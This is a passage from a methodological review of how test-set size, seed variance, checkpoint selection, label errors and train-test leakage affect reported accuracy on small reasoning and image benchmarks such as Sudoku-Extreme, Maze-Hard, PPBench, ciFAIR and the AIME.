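The same caution applies to experiments that remove one part of a network to see what it contributes. When Glass and colleagues let STRM read its answer from all its running averages instead of only the slow ones, two runs with different seeds scored 83.4% and 90.5%. Their average was 4.3 points lower than with the standard design, but the better run beat one of the two standard runs. A few more seeds might show whether the change matters, but more test puzzles would not.

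HRM's accuracy also varies between training runs by more than test-set noise can explain. The model card *HRM Sudoku-Extreme Checkpoints* reports 53% for a new training run, against the original 55%. This gap is about 18 standard errors on the full test set, so the two trained networks differ in accuracy, whether because of the seed or the training setup. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports Sudoku-Extreme scores as averages over three seeds with standard deviations, so readers can see the variation between runs.

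### Smaller tests under the same name

Running a slow network on 422,786 puzzles takes a lot of compute, so some studies use only part of the test set. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) introduced a random subset of 2,048 puzzles for quicker tests. At an accuracy of 86%, the margin of error on this subset is 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to track progress during development, but not to distinguish two networks whose accuracies differ by half a point.

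*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tested networks on 500 puzzles. One repeating network solved 51.4% and another solved 48.4%, a difference of 15 puzzles. This difference would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 12% of the puzzles were solved by one network but not the other, and the share could easily be higher for two networks that each solve about half. The study's main conclusion does not depend on this difference, because networks that process each puzzle only once solved almost none.

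*Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) reversed the usual ratio of training to test puzzles. It trained on the first million puzzles in the collection, used the next 1,000 for validation and tested on the 1,000 after those. A score of 90% on that test would have a margin of error of 1.9 points. More importantly, the score would be for a model trained on a thousand times as many puzzles as is usual for Sudoku-Extreme.

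### Choosing a checkpoint with test puzzles

During training, Glass and colleagues evaluated each network about 20 times on the first 10,368 test puzzles. They took the checkpoint with the highest score as the "best" one and ran it on the full test set. They note that the best score has a small selection bias, because the puzzles used to choose the checkpoint are part of the test set, while the final score has none.

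The direct effect on the full score is tiny. On 10,368 puzzles, a score near 88% has a standard error of 0.3 points. If all 20 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.6 points too high. These puzzles make up only 2.5% of the full test set, so this excess would raise the full score by about 0.015 points.

Having so many puzzles for choosing a checkpoint has a much larger effect. Picking the best checkpoint raised TRM's average from 77.3% to 88.3%. This improvement is real, since the chosen networks also do better on puzzles that weren't used to choose them. However, the best score comes from a method that used more than 11,000 puzzles, most of them for validation.

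Part of the improvement would still be possible with 1,000 puzzles. Holding back 100 would be enough to detect a fall from 88% to 70%, but not to rank checkpoints that differ by one or two percentage points. Developers can also check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules without knowing the solution, so they could choose checkpoints using unsolved puzzles. There is no equivalent check for most images or medical records.

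*Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion* (Qasim and Zhang, 2025) compares checkpoints chosen in different ways. Its method, CGAR, speeds up training by starting with fewer repetitions of the network. The paper reports CGAR's accuracy at the end of training, 86.02%, but ordinary TRM's highest test-set accuracy, 86.65%. Comparing both at the end of training, when TRM had 86.31%, reduces the gap from 0.63 to 0.29 points. Either gap exceeds the test-set noise, but the paper gives results for a single seed, and the differences between seeds in the experiments of Glass and colleagues were often larger.

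*Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) follows a cleaner procedure, choosing checkpoints on a separate validation set and reporting results on 1,000 fixed puzzles from the official test set. It also draws a new set of 1,000 training puzzles for each seed, so the spread between runs includes the effect of the training sample. With only 1,000 test puzzles, the margin of error is wider, about 1.9 points at 90% accuracy.

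### Maze-Hard and PPBench

Two other benchmarks from the same line of research have much smaller test sets. In Maze-Hard, a network must draw the shortest path through a 30×30 maze, with 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. PPBench, short for Pencil Puzzle Bench, contains 62,231 logic puzzles of 94 types. Glass and colleagues used six types, with 9,305 puzzles for training and 393 for testing, and a further 61 from a separate "golden" set. The last column below treats the two networks' errors as independent.

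| Test | Test items | STRM | TRM | 95% margin for TRM's score | Gap | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme, best checkpoint | 422,786 | 92.1% | 88.3% | 0.1 points | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Maze-Hard, best checkpoint | 1,000 | 94.2% | 94.5% | 1.4 | −0.3 | 2.0 |
| PPBench test set, average late in training | 393 | 81.0% | 73.4% | 4.4 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| PPBench golden set, average late in training | 61 | 67.6% | 60.7% | 12.3 | 6.9 | 17.0 |

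The Maze-Hard scores are a tie, as Glass and colleagues conclude. Test-set noise cannot easily explain the gap on the 393 PPBench puzzles, but it can easily explain the gap on the golden set. Both networks attempted the same puzzles, so the true margins of error are probably narrower, but even if the networks disagreed on only 10% of the golden puzzles, the margin of error there would be 7.7 points.

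STRM also led on each of the six PPBench puzzle types, but most of these leads are weak evidence by themselves. On the 30 tapa puzzles, its lead of 13.7 points was smaller than the unpaired margin of 24. The lead exceeded the unpaired margin only on the 72 heyawake puzzles, by 13.1 points to 11.7.

Glass and colleagues acknowledge that the PPBench sets are small, giving standard errors of about 2.2 and 6.3 points. They respond by averaging twelve evaluations from the second half of training, which helps with fluctuations between checkpoints. TRM, for example, solved 41 of the 61 golden puzzles at its best and 35 at the end. But every evaluation uses the same puzzles, so most of the noise from the choice of puzzles remains. They also trained TRM on PPBench only once, so its variation between training runs there is unknown. On Maze-Hard, where they trained it twice, the final weights scored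 72.1% with one seed and 93.8% with the other.

PPBench scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers divide the puzzles differently. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026) used four puzzle types, with 42 golden and 253 validation puzzles, and warns that its total is not comparable with that of the probabilistic TRM. On one type, its golden score was 88.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.0 between runs. The reported percentages imply that this type had nine golden puzzles and that every run solved eight. The score is still uncertain because there were so few puzzles, and the 95% Wilson interval for eight out of nine is 56.5% to 98.0%.

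*Resample the Answer* (2026) gives confidence intervals for differences between ways of using extra computing on a puzzle. For one comparison, the interval was 1.6 points wide on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and 3.1 points wide on 308 PPBench puzzles. The ratio of the widths is close to the 1.8 expected from the test-set sizes.

### Mazes with several right answers

The largest known source of error in Maze-Hard is its usual scoring method, and adding mazes would not remove it. Many of the mazes have several equally short paths, but only the one returned by a particular search program is scored as correct. Drozdova and colleagues' network matched this reference path in 77.9% of mazes and found a shortest path in 86.4%, so the usual score counted a correct answer as a mistake in 8.5% of mazes.

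The choice of search algorithm matters about as much. Etcheverry and colleagues trained a network in which each cell communicates only with its neighbours. It scored 86.6% with reference paths from one algorithm and 94.7% with paths from another. The difference is about six standard errors and almost as large as the 2025 improvement from HRM's 75% to TRM's 85%.

Augmentation can also introduce errors of this kind. The original TRM code rotated and reflected each training maze together with its reference path. But if the program that computes reference paths chooses between equally long paths by, say, going right rather than down, it will choose a different path in the rotated maze. Glass and colleagues found that training on the rotated labels reduced TRM's accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. After they recalculated the path for every transformed maze, TRM's best checkpoints averaged 94.5%, compared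 with the published 85.3%. Most of the apparent progress on this test since 2025 could therefore come from correcting the labels.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) observes that a network's wrong answers on Sudoku-Extreme often keep changing if it runs longer, while wrong answers on Maze-Hard mostly stay the same. It suggests one possible reason is that Maze-Hard has a single reference path for each maze, so a network that has found a different shortest path is marked wrong but has no error to correct. *Equilibrium Reasoners* avoids this problem by using Maze-Unique, a set of 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes that each have exactly one path.

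### Transformed copies in the test set

A large test set is also misleading if it contains transformed copies of training examples. Qasim and Zhang say they turned 1,000 Sudoku puzzles into a million by applying symmetries, then split the million into 800,000 for training and 200,000 for testing. With a random split, each original puzzle would have about 800 copies in the training set and 200 in the test set. The score would measure how well the network recognises new versions of puzzles it was trained on. The 200,000 test puzzles would also include only 1,000 essentially different ones.

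The reported results do not match this description, because Qasim and Zhang give scores for 423,168 test puzzles, not 200,000. They probably used the official test set of 422,786 puzzles. Padding its last batch to their batch size of 768 gives 551 full batches, or exactly 423,168 puzzles. The accuracy of their ordinary TRM, 86.65%, is also close to the original 87.4%.

Other details do not settle whether copies leaked between the training and test sets. The paper takes a gap of only 1.3 points between training and test accuracy as a sign of good generalisation, but leaked copies would also produce a small gap. It gives two different learning rates for the same experiments, so its description of the methods is unreliable in other places too. The developers' model card, *CGAR*, repeats the figure of 423,168 and lists a program for loading puzzles, but no separate one for splitting them.

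Drozdova and colleagues state that no official test puzzle can be turned into a training puzzle by relabelling digits, rearranging rows and columns, or flipping the grid. These symmetries therefore do no harm if the official split was used, and researchers can create as many transformed copies of the training puzzles as they like. The safe order is to split the puzzles first and augment afterwards.

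Copies are harder to avoid when the whole domain is small. A 4×4 Sudoku has only 288 possible solution grids, but each grid gives many puzzles, depending on which cells are filled in at the start. *What must be built in?* (2026), a study of small brain-like networks, notes that splitting the data by puzzle would put every test solution in the training set too, so a network could recognise the solution instead of working it out. The study therefore held out 58 of the 288 grids and tested on puzzles with those solutions. It also used an equally large test set of new puzzles whose solutions did occur in training. The difference between the two scores measures how far a network relies on familiar solutions.

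Held-out grids can still resemble training grids. The 288 grids form 12 classes of 24, and grids in the same class differ only in how their digits are labelled. Holding out 58 grids at random leaves members of every class in the training set, so the study includes a stricter check that uses eight whole classes for training, one for validation and three for testing. With only three test classes, even thousands of test puzzles would give little information about how performance varies from class to class.

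### Small image collections

Datasets of photographs contain near-duplicates rather than exact symmetries. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100 had near-duplicates in the training set. They replaced these test images to make a cleaner version, ciFAIR.

The effect of duplicates grows with the training set. In CIFAR-10, the 3.3% of test images with near-duplicates in the training set amounts to 330 images. If each has one near-duplicate among the 50,000 training images, a random training set of 500 would contain about three of these near-duplicates, too few to affect the score much. With the full training set, if a network that is right on 90% of other test images got all 330 right, its score would rise by about 0.3 points. Duplicates can therefore make a learning curve look slightly too steep.

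*Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark of five datasets, which include medical and satellite images as well as ciFAIR-10, a cleaned version of CIFAR-10. The benchmark uses 500 labelled ciFAIR-10 images for training and validation combined, and 10,000 for testing. Its dataset of 200 bird species is split more evenly, with 5,994 images for training and validation and 5,794 for testing. Both test sets are large enough to keep the margin of error to about 1.3 percentage points or less.

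On this benchmark, Brigato and colleagues compared an ordinary network with ten specialised methods published between 2017 and 2021. They tuned the ordinary network's settings carefully on validation images, and only one specialised method, from 2019, clearly beat it. The large test sets made the comparison precise, but it also needed careful tuning to be fair. If the ordinary network had kept poor default settings, a test on 10,000 images would have shown a statistically convincing advantage for methods that do not outperform a well-tuned network.

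### Mathematics tests with 30 questions

Research on language models has often combined a small training set with an even smaller test set. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Among other tests, they used the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. When they made the model reason for longer, its score rose from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17.

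Each question on a 30-question test is worth 3.3 points. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 9 points and the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way, so the rise by itself is weak evidence.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-examined many results of this kind in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They found that changing only the random seed made scores on small mathematics tests vary with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. When models were tested under the same procedure, many improvements credited to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, shrank or disappeared. Gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions held up better. Averaging over many attempts at each question removes most of this randomness, but not the uncertainty that comes from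 testing on only 30 questions.

The 2025 scores are out of date, because the strongest language models now solve nearly all AIME problems. But a model that fails one such problem in ten could still get a perfect score on 30 questions.
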